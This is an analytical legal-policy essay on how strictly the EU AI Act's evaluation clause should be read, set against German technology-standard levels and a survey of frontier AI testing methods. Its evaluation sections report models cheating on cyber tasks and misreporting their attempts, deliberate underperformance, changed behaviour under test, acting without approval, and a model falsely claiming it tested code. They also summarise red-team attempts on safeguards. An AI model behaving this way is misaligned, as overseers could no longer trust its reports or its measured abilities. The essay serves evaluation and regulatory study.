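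These results are good evidence of ability outside the test, because the software and its flaws are real. But the test leaves out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that normally confines such code. A real attacker would have to defeat those too, and might then have to move through a company's network without its staff noticing.

Testers use simulated networks, often called cyber ranges, to measure these later stages of an attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) makes several of them openly available so that other teams can repeat the tests. The leading systems completed a non-trivial share of the tasks, including some that required going beyond the first machine they entered, but they could not yet reliably carry out whole attacks. It is still unclear how well success on a cyber range predicts success against a company with alert defenders.

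Models can also look more capable than they are by cheating on agent tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to complete a cyber task by means that the rules excluded. The institute counts such attempts with an automated monitor, which may miss some, and manually reviews transcripts before publishing capability results. Asking the model whether it cheated cannot replace these checks, because models described their own attempts as wrong less than half the time. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

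Despite this weakness, agent tasks are well established. Anthropic and the UK institute both use them, and researchers at UC Berkeley worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several universities on ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 real flaws.

### Task length

Scores on different agent tasks are hard to compare, so some testers convert them into a length of time. They first measure or estimate how long skilled people need for each task. They then fit a curve to the model's results, for example:

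*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *p* is the model's chance of success, and *h* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The exponent *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

The UK AI Security Institute says that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the doubling time for performance in some areas at eight months.

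Such a trend helps testers predict when they will need harder tasks, but it is less useful for judging any particular danger. The institute calls its set of cyber tasks narrow, and two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, it found the model especially strong where success was easy to measure and feedback was plentiful, but still below expert level in open-ended research and conceptual argument. A single figure for task length would not show this difference. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

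### Human uplift trials in biology

Hong and colleagues ran the largest randomised uplift trial so far in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a type of virus that does not cause disease. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use AI models with their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

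In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

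The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. These results suggest a modest benefit, though the range includes no effect.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. The study had only 57 participants, and 47 of them typically did one task each. Its result is still compatible with the laboratory trial, because a model can give a beginner the answer to a written question, but the beginner still has to handle the cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because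 video shows manual skills better than text does.

The main weaknesses of laboratory trials are the time and money they take and their low statistical power. This trial took about 22,000 hours of participants' time. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund it, but developers can hardly run a trial this large for every release. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

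Expert panels are cheaper but much less consistent. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with chemical and biological weapons. Two of the chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated it zero. The average of three such ratings would depend heavily on whom Anthropic had invited.

### How elicitation changes the results

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the AI models often did better alone than the beginners who were using them. The beginners had not used all of the models' ability, and professional testers can also fail to do so. Fine-tuning can help by teaching the model to apply what it knows in the form the test requires.

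Even a simple change to how a model is tested can raise its score. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, with up to 16 points for each flaw. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 points in a single uninterrupted attempt. It averaged 12.61 when the testers' software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early.

A larger change affected Anthropic's test of designing RNA sequences, a skill relevant to both medicine and weapons. In the standard version, the model had two hours and no earlier attempts to learn from. In the extended version, it had 24 hours, twice the budget for text and eight graded reports from an older model. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the extended version. The standard version allows a fairer comparison with the 57 people who had taken the test, because they had no earlier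 reports either. But someone trying to misuse the model would not have to withhold such reports from it.

Developers often test a version of a model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. However, tests on such a version may underestimate what the released model could do once someone got past its safeguards. The version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic prepared for this purpose still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that some of its scientific weaknesses were worse than in the released model.

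Differences in elicitation also make results hard to compare between laboratories. METR had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 for its own tests, so it could not have repeated everything that Anthropic did. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 models, but before publishing it, the institute had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies.

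Two teams may be testing different models under the same name. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's apps passed blocked prompts to an older model, whereas most evaluators used an interface that refused them. Evaluators could count refusals as failures and score the new model alone, or let the older model answer and score a mixture of the two.

### Adversarial testing of safeguards

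Anthropic hired several outside companies to look for ways around Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, while 10a Labs used more than 6,700 prompts. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that got useful information on only 2 of 200 questions. None of the three obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed them against its own policy on what the model may help with and concluded that none was critical. A stricter reviewer might have counted more of them as failures, so the result depends partly on who decides what the safeguards should stop.

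A successful attack on the system that customers use is strong evidence of a weakness that others could exploit. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of safety, because real attackers may have more time and try ideas the testers did not think of. Just sending more prompts does not solve this, because testing thousands of variations on one idea reveals little about whether a different idea would work. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the UK institute had found that every model it tested was still vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards.

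### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of tests

Capability tests are unreliable if a model deliberately underperforms. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports the UK institute's finding that models can sometimes do this when prompted to. Unprompted underperformance is harder to detect, because the tester sees only a poor result.

Anthropic checks its test transcripts for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. For Mythos 5.1, a grading model read 500 randomly chosen transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cyber tests, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for deliberate underperformance. If the grader can recognise every visible sign, it is unlikely that more than about 0.6% of the biology transcripts or 1% of the cyber transcripts contain one. These limits do not cover underperformance that leaves no visible sign. Anthropic calls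 the check lightweight, and it regards results from other tests as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor than earlier models.

Models may also behave differently because they notice a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to its press release (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). Anthropic found that the internal states of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Testers can therefore show that the problem exists but do not yet have a proven way to correct a score for it.

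### Audits of a model's goals

Unlike capability tests, audits measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In Anthropic's automated audit, two other models act as investigators and each work through about 2,100 written scenarios, for a total of about 4,100 investigations of each model under test. The investigators may play a user who asks for something harmful or set up a task in which breaking a rule would be convenient. Anthropic then scores the tested model on dozens of behaviours, such as deceiving users or ignoring explicit limits.

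There is some evidence that these audits predict real behaviour. The audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Opus 5 to act without a required approval. Anthropic's monitoring of real use inside the company also found such behaviour, though the concerning cases it caught were less than 0.01% of monitored responses.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. It has since added similar scenarios to its audit, which suggests that earlier versions had not covered the problem well.

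Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic uses a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each word, into ordinary language. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote a computer game and claimed to have tested the result. The tool's description of the model's activations included the words "never actually ran it in the session". The description was correct, because the model had no means of running code.

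Testers can rarely check a description so easily. If the tool indicates that a model regards a conversation as a test, as in another of Anthropic's examples, testers have no independent record to check this against. Anthropic used a version of Claude to search for discrepancies, mostly in transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so the findings do not show how common discrepancies are. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that the author was Claude. This bias is small, but it is a reason to have people or other companies' models check the work.

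*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report for the UK institute, describes such methods as a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for weaker oversight elsewhere. Simpler tools that read a model's internal states are more mature. Anthropic already uses one to screen Fable 5.1's traffic for cyber requests, but recognising the subject of a conversation is much easier than establishing a model's goals.

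### Where the methods stand

The table gives each method one to three points each for recognition and proof in practice. The scores are illustrative judgements made for this report, and other assessors could reasonably disagree, as they do about established technologies. Kumari and colleagues cite an internal NASA review in which unclear definitions of readiness levels led to conflicting ratings of the same technology.

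A method needs three points on each scale to reach the lowest level. It needs at least two points for proof to reach the middle level, where its suitability must appear assured. A method with one point for proof is at the highest level if there is good evidence that the danger or error it tests for is real and no proven method can detect it. Methods that meet none of these conditions are not assigned a level.

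| Method and purpose | Recognition | Proof in practice | German level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing, to find weaknesses in safeguards | 3 | 3 | Lowest |
| Exploit tests on real software | 3 | 2 | Middle |
| Elicitation with tools, extra time and fine-tuning | 3 | 2 | Middle |
| Randomised laboratory trials of human uplift | 3 | 2 | Middle |
| Simulated networks, to predict whole attacks | 2 | 1 | Highest |
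| Tests for deliberate underperformance and awareness of tests | 2 | 1 | Highest |
| Automated audits of behaviour | 2 | 1 | Highest |
| Interpretability, to establish a model's goals | 1 | 1 | Highest |
| Question sets, to predict harm | 3 | 1 | None |
| Task length, to predict a particular harm | 2 | 1 | None |
| Adversarial testing, to show that safeguards have no weaknesses | 3 | 1 | None |

Nobody has yet shown that the methods at the highest level in this table work well, so "highest" does not mean "best". A provider that used only methods from those four rows would have a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

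Laboratory trials get two points for proof. The design has a long record in medicine, and it measures what people achieve in a laboratory instead of inferring it from answers to questions. The trials do not get a third point because none can directly test whether results from students in a supervised laboratory apply to a determined group working in secret. Their placement is open to dispute, since the largest trial so far was inconclusive, but that was because too few people completed the tasks, which a larger or longer trial could correct.

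Adversarial testing is at the lowest level, even though particular attacks go out of date quickly, because the score is for the general practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Software companies relied on this practice long before they had language models. A new automated attacker might be at the middle level until other teams have used it successfully.

The table places question sets at no level as predictors of harm, but this does not apply to less demanding uses, where they do better. They are cheap to run, and a sudden rise in the score is a good reason to run more expensive tests. They can also support the use of the Code's exception for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one.

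Automated audits are the method closest to a higher rating. They would deserve two points for proof if their findings matched what monitoring later found in several models from different companies. So far, the evidence is one company's comparison of its own audit with its own monitoring.

### How methods expire

Unlike a security product, an evaluation can become obsolete because the models improve. Once most models score near the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish between them, a problem called saturation. Anthropic has retired CyberGym, an older cyber benchmark, for this reason. It also no longer runs a set of automated AI research tasks, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns, a version without refusals scored high enough to suggest a serious risk. Anthropic called the result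 inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated.

Testers drop other tests because they no longer trust them. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test of DNA design because its grading may reject designs that would work and accept others that would not. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, so the test still had plenty of room for higher scores.

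Replacement tests are not always ready in time. In an outside review of Anthropic's findings on biological and chemical risk, MCNAIR traced the newest automated test for novel weapons to a system card of 28 May 2026. Anthropic has since released several more capable models. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this conclusion "much less clear" than for previous models.

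As tests become outdated, developers rely more on experience that outsiders cannot repeat. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace its researchers mainly because its staff used the model extensively in their own work and found it far from able to do so. It supports this conclusion with an internal test in which the model has to find the causes of real problems that its engineers have solved. Such a test may predict performance at Anthropic better than a public benchmark would, but it depends on the company's private code and messages.

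Slow methods have the opposite problem, because the models can be out of date before the results appear. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues began in June 2025, and their paper came out almost eight months later, in February 2026. The UK institute estimates that performance in some areas doubled in about that length of time. The trial's design can still be used, but its estimate of 1.4 applies to the models of mid-2025 and to beginners who had four hours of training in using them.

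The levels in the table therefore apply to methods, and a particular edition of a test can lose its level before the method does. The Firefox test can still show that a new model is able to write exploits. But because 98% of attempts already succeed, it can hardly show whether that model is more dangerous than Mythos 5.1, so for that purpose it probably no longer belongs at the middle level.

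## Which German level the AI Act's requirement most resembles

A court deciding how demanding the evaluation clause is could adopt the substance of any of the three German levels, or give the clause a European meaning that varies between parts of a test. Two situations show how these readings differ. In one, two laboratories have used a new elicitation technique successfully, but other providers have not tried it. In the other, researchers know that models can underperform on purpose, but nobody has a proven way to detect it.

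### The case for settled practice

The word "standardised" is the best argument for the lowest level, the recognised rules of technology. People usually standardise a method after agreeing on it, so a duty to use standardised protocols looks like a duty to follow the consensus. The Commission's 2022 definition for high-risk systems also relies on consolidated findings and leaves out experimental work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trend towards more standardised evaluation, citing the EU's Code, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the G7's reporting framework as examples.

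The threat of fines adds to this case. EU courts require a clear legal basis for a penalty, and a provider can more easily find out what its competitors usually do than where the forefront of research lies. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the Act's rules for high-risk systems similarly. Teichmann ties the state of the art to what competent peers would do at present, rather than to outdated or purely theoretical methods, and expects providers to adopt safer methods once they are established in the industry.

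Those rules, however, refer to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and the evaluation clause does not. At the lowest level, "state of the art" would also add very little to the clause's requirements. Of the eleven methods in the earlier table, only adversarial testing to find weaknesses reached that level, and the clause already names adversarial testing. The ratings are rough, but even if two or three more methods reached that level, a provider might have replaced its model before it had to adopt the new elicitation technique.

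### The case for proven methods

The German text of the clause uses the name of the middle level, but that is weak evidence of what a term means in EU law. The parallel with best available techniques is more useful because it comes from EU law. Kumari and colleagues point out that Germany's emissions law uses both terms, which suggests that the two are closely related but not identical. They add that legal scholars consider the German middle level at least as demanding as best available techniques. A judge could therefore arrive close to the middle level without knowing Kalkar, by asking which advanced methods work in practice and are available to the sector.

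The Code's definition also fits, since it places the state of the art a step above what providers accept as best practice. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue in a policy memo that acceptance by providers therefore cannot validate a method, and that the wider community of experts has to do so. According to The Future Society's summary of the memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), anyone can advance the forefront if peer review, independent reproduction or structured questioning of experts supports their claim.

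The memo proposes three criteria. A method must be available, meaning providers can technically adopt it. It must be proportionate, with the best balance of effectiveness and burden, although uncertain or elevated risks can justify more expensive methods. Outsiders must also be able to verify the claims made for it. This combination comes closest to the middle German level, because the availability criterion excludes methods that do not exist yet and none of the criteria depends on how many providers already use the method.

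The memo requires slightly less proof than German law does, because experts can agree that a test should work before anyone has shown that it does. One of its 17 authors, Marta Ziosi, was also a vice-chair of a group that drafted the Code, so the memo is well informed about the Code but hardly an independent check on it.

The rules on rigour in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) disfavour methods that are merely new. Under Recital (f), a more efficient alternative counts as an advance in the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate that it is at least as safe or secure. These provisions support the middle level, even though the Code's definition refers to the "forefront" of research, where many methods are unproven.

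A more serious problem is that such proof is often missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence that AI risk management works in the real world, and only four of the eleven entries in the earlier table scored more than one point for proof in practice. A middle-level duty would therefore require much of providers when they test for hacking ability but little when they test for deception. This limitation does not rule out the middle level, since emissions law shares it, but it leaves open what a provider must do when no test is good enough.

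### The case from the size of the harm

The harm AI could cause is a reason to consider the highest level. The German ministry's manual calls for a stricter level when the danger is greater, and the Constitutional Court required a lower probability of an accident as the possible harm increased. An engineered pandemic could kill more people than a reactor accident, so anyone who wants a weaker standard for AI than for nuclear power has to explain why.

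The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that nobody can fully assess with the available scientific data. Deliberate underperformance fits this description well. But the recital concludes only that signatories should consider where model adoption and development are heading when they identify risks, and it does not require them to have a test that does not yet exist.

The German airbag judgment distinguishes what a manufacturer must know from what it must build, and a court could apply the same distinction to AI providers. It could expect a provider to know about a danger that a single sound experiment has shown, but still judge the provider's tests against methods that work.

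The wording of the clause supports this limit. It does not mention science, and a provider can evaluate a model in accordance with a tool only if the tool exists. The Act's rules for high-risk systems also take account of what is possible. As Teichmann notes, providers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered even the phrase "as far as possible" in the Commission's 2021 proposal unworkable, because it did not allow cost to be considered. The highest German level would be even harder to apply, because it could require more than any developer can do.

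### A European meaning for each part of a test

Since terms of EU law have a meaning independent of national law, a court does not have to choose a German level. It could divide an evaluation into components and set a suitable standard for each. Many sciences have settled practices for fixing a scoring rule in advance and keeping complete records, so a court could expect providers to follow them. Elicitation changes with each generation of models, so a court could expect advanced methods. For deliberate underperformance by a model, it could expect the provider to follow the research and explain what its checks might miss.

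These results are sensible, and the Code already sets different requirements for different tasks, but it specifies which requirement applies to each. The evaluation clause uses "state of the art" once, for protocols and tools together, so a provider could not tell from it where one component ends and the next begins. For example, the number of attempts a model gets affects both the statistical reliability of a test and how much of the model's ability the test brings out.

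The middle level produces almost the same results without this problem. If all providers already keep records in the best proven way, the middle level requires no more than the lowest. It requires more in elicitation, where a better method may be proven before most providers adopt it. The legal standard is the same in both cases, and providers' duties vary because some methods have developed further than others.

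### What "standardised" describes

The choice between the lowest and middle levels depends largely on the word "standardised". It could mean that the field has settled on the content of a method, or that testers have fixed a procedure that others can repeat, even if the method is new. The English text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, is also grammatically ambiguous, since the adjective may apply to "protocols" alone or to "protocols and tools".

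The rest of the clause gives a better clue, because it includes adversarial testing among the evaluations that providers must carry out in accordance with standardised protocols. Testers can standardise how much time the attackers get, which safeguards are switched on, what counts as a success and how to record it, even when the attacks are new. The same is true of tests that use a new elicitation technique. If "standardised" covered only settled content, testers could use only attacks that the whole field already knew, which are the ones a provider is most likely to have blocked.

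On this reading, "standardised" still requires more than "documented", a word the clause uses separately. A standardised procedure has to exist before the test, whereas a team can improvise a test and document it afterwards. A critic could call this difference small, but it matters because testers who choose their scoring after seeing the results can make almost any model look safe.

### Whether the Code can define the Act's words

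The Code's definition supports the middle level only if a court accepts it as evidence of what the Act means. The Commission and the AI Board consider the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. This implies that a provider who follows it properly does enough, but not that a provider who does less breaks the law. The independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting likewise say that the safety chapter specifies "a way of complying" with part of the Act.

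The finding that the Code is adequate is better evidence against the highest German level than against the lowest. A code based on the forefront of today's research would not be adequate if the Act required tests that do not exist yet, but it would be adequate if the Act required only accepted practice, because it requires more than that.

The Code also came about a year after the Act, and a voluntary document cannot change what the legislature enacted. But the Act provides for codes of practice to help apply Article 55, so judges would probably treat the Code as informed commentary. Without the Code, the case for the middle level would rest on the absence of the words "generally acknowledged", the parallel with best available techniques, and the purpose of testing models whose abilities change quickly. That case would be weaker, but still somewhat stronger than the case for settled practice.

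### When no adequate test exists

| Reading | A new technique that two laboratories have used successfully | Underperformance that nobody can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | The provider may wait until most others use it | The usual tests are enough |
| Middle level | The provider must use it | The provider must use the best checks there are; the clause does not prevent release |
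| Highest level | The provider must use it if the evidence shows that it is necessary | No release if the evidence shows that a reliable check is necessary |
| By component | The provider must use it, because it concerns elicitation | The provider must use advanced checks and explain their limits; the effect on release is unclear |

The middle and highest levels differ most when no good test exists. Suppose a provider worries that its model is deliberately underperforming on tests. At the middle level, the provider would meet the evaluation clause by fine-tuning the model, searching the transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance and reporting what these checks could miss, even if the model had hidden a dangerous ability. At the highest level, if the evidence showed that a reliable check was necessary, the provider could not release the model until it had one.

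Measure 4.2 of the Code closes much of this gap for signatories, because it lets them proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. In the report to the AI Office, they must justify their decision in detail, including the safety margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

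The rule is still weaker than the highest German level. The Constitutional Court required the licensing authority to be satisfied that damage was practically excluded. Under the Code, the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, using criteria it writes itself, and may estimate the risk in a single word, such as "moderate". It could therefore accept a risk even if damage was not practically excluded. Measure 4.2 also does not bind providers that have not signed the Code.

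All providers of these models have a separate duty under Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a provider runs the best available tests, learns almost nothing about a grave risk and releases the model without further safeguards, it may have complied with the evaluation clause but broken this duty.

The Commission can sometimes act before a model is released. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation reproduced by the Future of Life Institute lets it order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, in particular to keep a model off the market. It needs prima facie evidence of an infringement, so it would have to link its doubts about the model to a duty the provider seems to have broken.

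Teichmann connects the state of the art to this question most directly. Teichmann reads the rules for high-risk systems to mean that a provider should not deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk. Using the best methods is then necessary but not sufficient. The acceptable risk also shrinks over time, because a provider can no longer justify a danger that others have learned to control.

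Elsewhere in the article, Teichmann is more lenient. If nobody yet knows how to remove a remaining risk, the provider might argue that it has reduced the risk as far as current technology allows, and that the risk is acceptable until a solution appears. Teichmann's example is an AI system that balances an electricity grid and could cause an outage in very rare conditions. The two positions are compatible if acceptability depends on the size of the harm. People may tolerate a rare power cut on these terms, but they are unlikely to tolerate an undetected ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

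Separating testing from acceptability also answers part of the argument for the highest level. The law can use "state of the art" to require the best tests that work, and a separate rule to prevent a release when those tests leave too much uncertainty.

### The best-supported reading

The evaluation clause most resembles the middle German level. A provider must use advanced methods that it has good reason to believe work, even if most of its competitors don't use them, and others must be able to repeat its procedures. If no such method exists, the provider must use the best partial one and disclose its limits. A court would express this as a European standard, without needing to mention German law.

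This reading deserves moderate confidence. There is about a two-in-three chance that a court would adopt a standard of this strength, and a one-in-five chance that it would settle for accepted practice. Most of the remaining probability is for a meaning that openly varies by component. The highest level is the least likely, at perhaps one in twenty, because the wording of the clause and the Commission's approval of the Code both count against it. These estimates are rough and based on texts and analogies, not on court rulings about the clause.

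EU courts would decide for themselves which level the Act requires, because they defer to the Commission on complex technical assessments but not on what a legal term means. They could treat the absence of "generally acknowledged" as a drafting accident and apply the more lenient standard throughout the Act. They could accept the middle level but refuse to uphold a fine unless the provider could have known beforehand that the AI Office expected a particular method. Or they could rely on the purpose of Article 55 and hold that a provider may not release a model when it cannot assess a grave risk.

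A harmonised standard would reduce the number of disputes but would not settle which level the Act requires. A court would have to return to that question if someone showed that the standard had fallen behind.

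## When the regulated developers produce the state of the art

To show that a standard for testing AI has fallen behind, someone needs a better test and a model to try it on. The companies regulated by the evaluation clause control most of these tests and models, so how strict the clause is depends partly on what they choose to investigate, use and publish.

### How the circle works

Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected that standards follow industry practice while industry practice follows standards. An outsider could break that circle with an experiment, but for frontier models the outsider usually needs the companies' help. The full circle has six steps:

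1. A few companies build the most capable models.
2. Their staff encounter new abilities before anyone else and devise many of the tests for them.
3. The companies decide who may test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, and they have the computing power that long tests need.
4. They choose which methods and results to publish.
5. Regulators, standards committees and courts work out the state of the art largely from what the companies use and publish.
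6. The law judges the companies' tests by that level.

Suppose a provider discovers that its model breaks into far more test networks if it can keep notes between attempts. If the provider publishes this, the AI Office can expect other providers to allow notes in their tests too. If it says nothing, and no outsider has enough access to make the same discovery, the old test remains the best one known and every provider passes it, without anyone having to lie or make an agreement.

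The Code partly lets providers set the standard they must meet, because it defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as best. Where the Code requires only "appropriate" measures, the companies' shared habits may be enough. Evaluations and elicitation must go beyond best practice to the forefront of research, which a university can advance without any provider's agreement. Providers also have less control over the minimum conditions for elicitation, since one of them depends on what people who misuse models can do.

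Existing industry practice still has an influence through the Code's detailed requirements. The European Commission's text of the Code lists qualifications for people who run evaluations, such as having designed a published method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or having worked in the field for three years. Many people who meet these conditions will have learned the job at the regulated companies. Academics can also qualify through a doctorate or similar research experience.

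A provider can also rely on older testing. It may skip some work if its new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the earlier tests missed a danger, the provider may have no such grounds, and the model could still qualify.

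### Better methods become duties

A company that proves a new test works may have to use it for every later model, and its rivals may have to adopt it too. The German economist Bonus (1991) made this objection to state-of-the-art clauses in emissions law in *Umweltpolitik in der Sozialen Marktwirtschaft*. He argued that the clauses slow the technical progress legislators hoped to harness for the environment, because any invention that authorities soon impose on all emitters threatens to raise everyone's costs.

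Bonus claimed only that companies would invent more clean techniques if cleaner production were profitable, not that they would otherwise stop inventing them. The article has no measurements to support this argument, and Bonus wanted to replace technical requirements with prices or tradable permits. The argument also applies less well to AI tests than to filters, because a filter is mostly a cost to the factory, whereas an AI provider may learn from a better test how to improve its product.

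### When silence pays

Whether a company gains from keeping a better method secret depends on whether it wants to use the method itself. Suppose a new test delays each release by three weeks, and each week of delay costs a company €5 million if its rivals release on time but only €1 million if they have to wait as well.

| What the company does | Cost per release |
|---|---|
| Uses the test and keeps it secret | €15 million |
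| Uses the test and publishes it, so that rivals must use it too | €3 million |
| Neither uses nor publishes the test | Nothing |

A company that has decided to use the test saves €12 million by publishing it, while a company that would rather not use it saves €3 million by not publishing. Secrecy therefore appeals most to the reluctant companies, which are the ones the law most needs to influence.

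Elicitation techniques complicate this calculation because they are also commercially valuable. A technique that gets a model to complete more hacking tasks in a test may also help it complete more ordinary programming tasks for customers. If publishing the technique would cost the company more than €12 million in lost business, the company would do better to use it in secret. It may then test its own models well without improving the public standard.

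Companies also have reason to hide what a better method costs. Bonus observed that businesses guard their costs of reducing emissions because a regulator who knew them could keep demanding further reductions on the ground that they would not be expensive. An AI provider could similarly say that it cannot afford to run a hundred attempts per task, and outsiders would find that claim hard to check.

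### How a weak practice becomes the norm

A standard can also be low when nothing is kept secret. In his lecture *Technischer Sachverstand in der Umweltpolitik*, Müller (1988), an official of the German environment ministry, describes how the government limited sulphur in light heating oil and diesel fuel in 1975. Refineries already knew how to remove the sulphur using hydrogen, which they also produced as a by-product of making petrol. The government set the limit at 0.3% by weight, the level at which this by-product exactly covered the hydrogen they needed. The limit suited the refineries' economic interests, and meeting it required no new technique.

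Müller concluded that deciding what counts as the state of the art is never purely objective, because people cannot separate what is technically possible from what someone is willing to pay for. The legislature had wanted environmental law to advance with technology, but according to Müller, the authorities applying the law settled for the technical status quo in important areas.

Something similar could happen with the number of attempts a model gets in a cyber test. If every provider allows ten because ten fits between the end of training and the planned release, a committee looking for common ground may write ten into its standard. The number would then look like a scientific judgement, even though nobody had compared the results of ten attempts with those of a hundred.

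### The "cartel of silence"

German critics of environmental law call companies' reluctance to reveal better techniques the *Schweigekartell der Oberingenieure*, or senior engineers' cartel of silence. They complain that engineers in industry know how to make plants cleaner but keep quiet, because the authorities would require the cleaner techniques everywhere if they learned of them. The origin of the phrase is hard to trace, and its popularity does not show that engineers behaved this way.

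Müller supports part of the complaint, though without using the phrase. Several ways of removing sulphur from power-station flue gas were already the state of the art in West Germany in the early 1970s, and plants in Japan and the United States used them in the following years. The federal government only began to discuss specific limits in 1977 and adopted them in 1983. Even the manufacturers of the equipment held back from promoting it, because they supplied other technology to the same power stations and felt obliged to show solidarity with the operators.

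This is evidence that people who would gain from a stricter rule may still not argue for it. It is weaker evidence of a cartel of silence, because the equipment makers were suppliers, not the operators' own engineers, and the process was in use in Japan, so it was hardly secret. Müller also blamed the authorities, which followed decrees from North Rhine-Westphalia, a coal-mining state that paid close attention to costs. In Müller's account, public alarm about dying forests strongly influenced the 1983 limits, and the actual state of the art was not decisive.

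Operators were also slow to help prove that better techniques worked. In 1979 the government started a programme, initially worth 560 million marks, to show that old plants could meet modern standards. It offered to pay half of an operator's investment, but operators accepted the money hesitantly. The authorities wanted to use the results to order improvements at other old plants. Operators may have worried that a successful demonstration would lead to such orders, or they may simply not have wanted to pay the other half.

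The car industry provides the best evidence that engineers can jointly hold back a technology. According to the law firm Schoenherr, engineers from leading German manufacturers met regularly in working groups from 2009 to discuss how diesel cars could meet emission rules. The cars inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) reports that for more than five years the companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. A small tank saves space, but the car must then use less fluid or be refilled more often.

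On 8 July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen Group had broken competition law by limiting technical development. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The diesel cars had to meet fixed emission limits, not a state-of-the-art clause. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) points out that the Commission did not decide whether the cars met those limits. The case shows that carmakers colluded over a clean technology, but not that state-of-the-art clauses cause such collusion.

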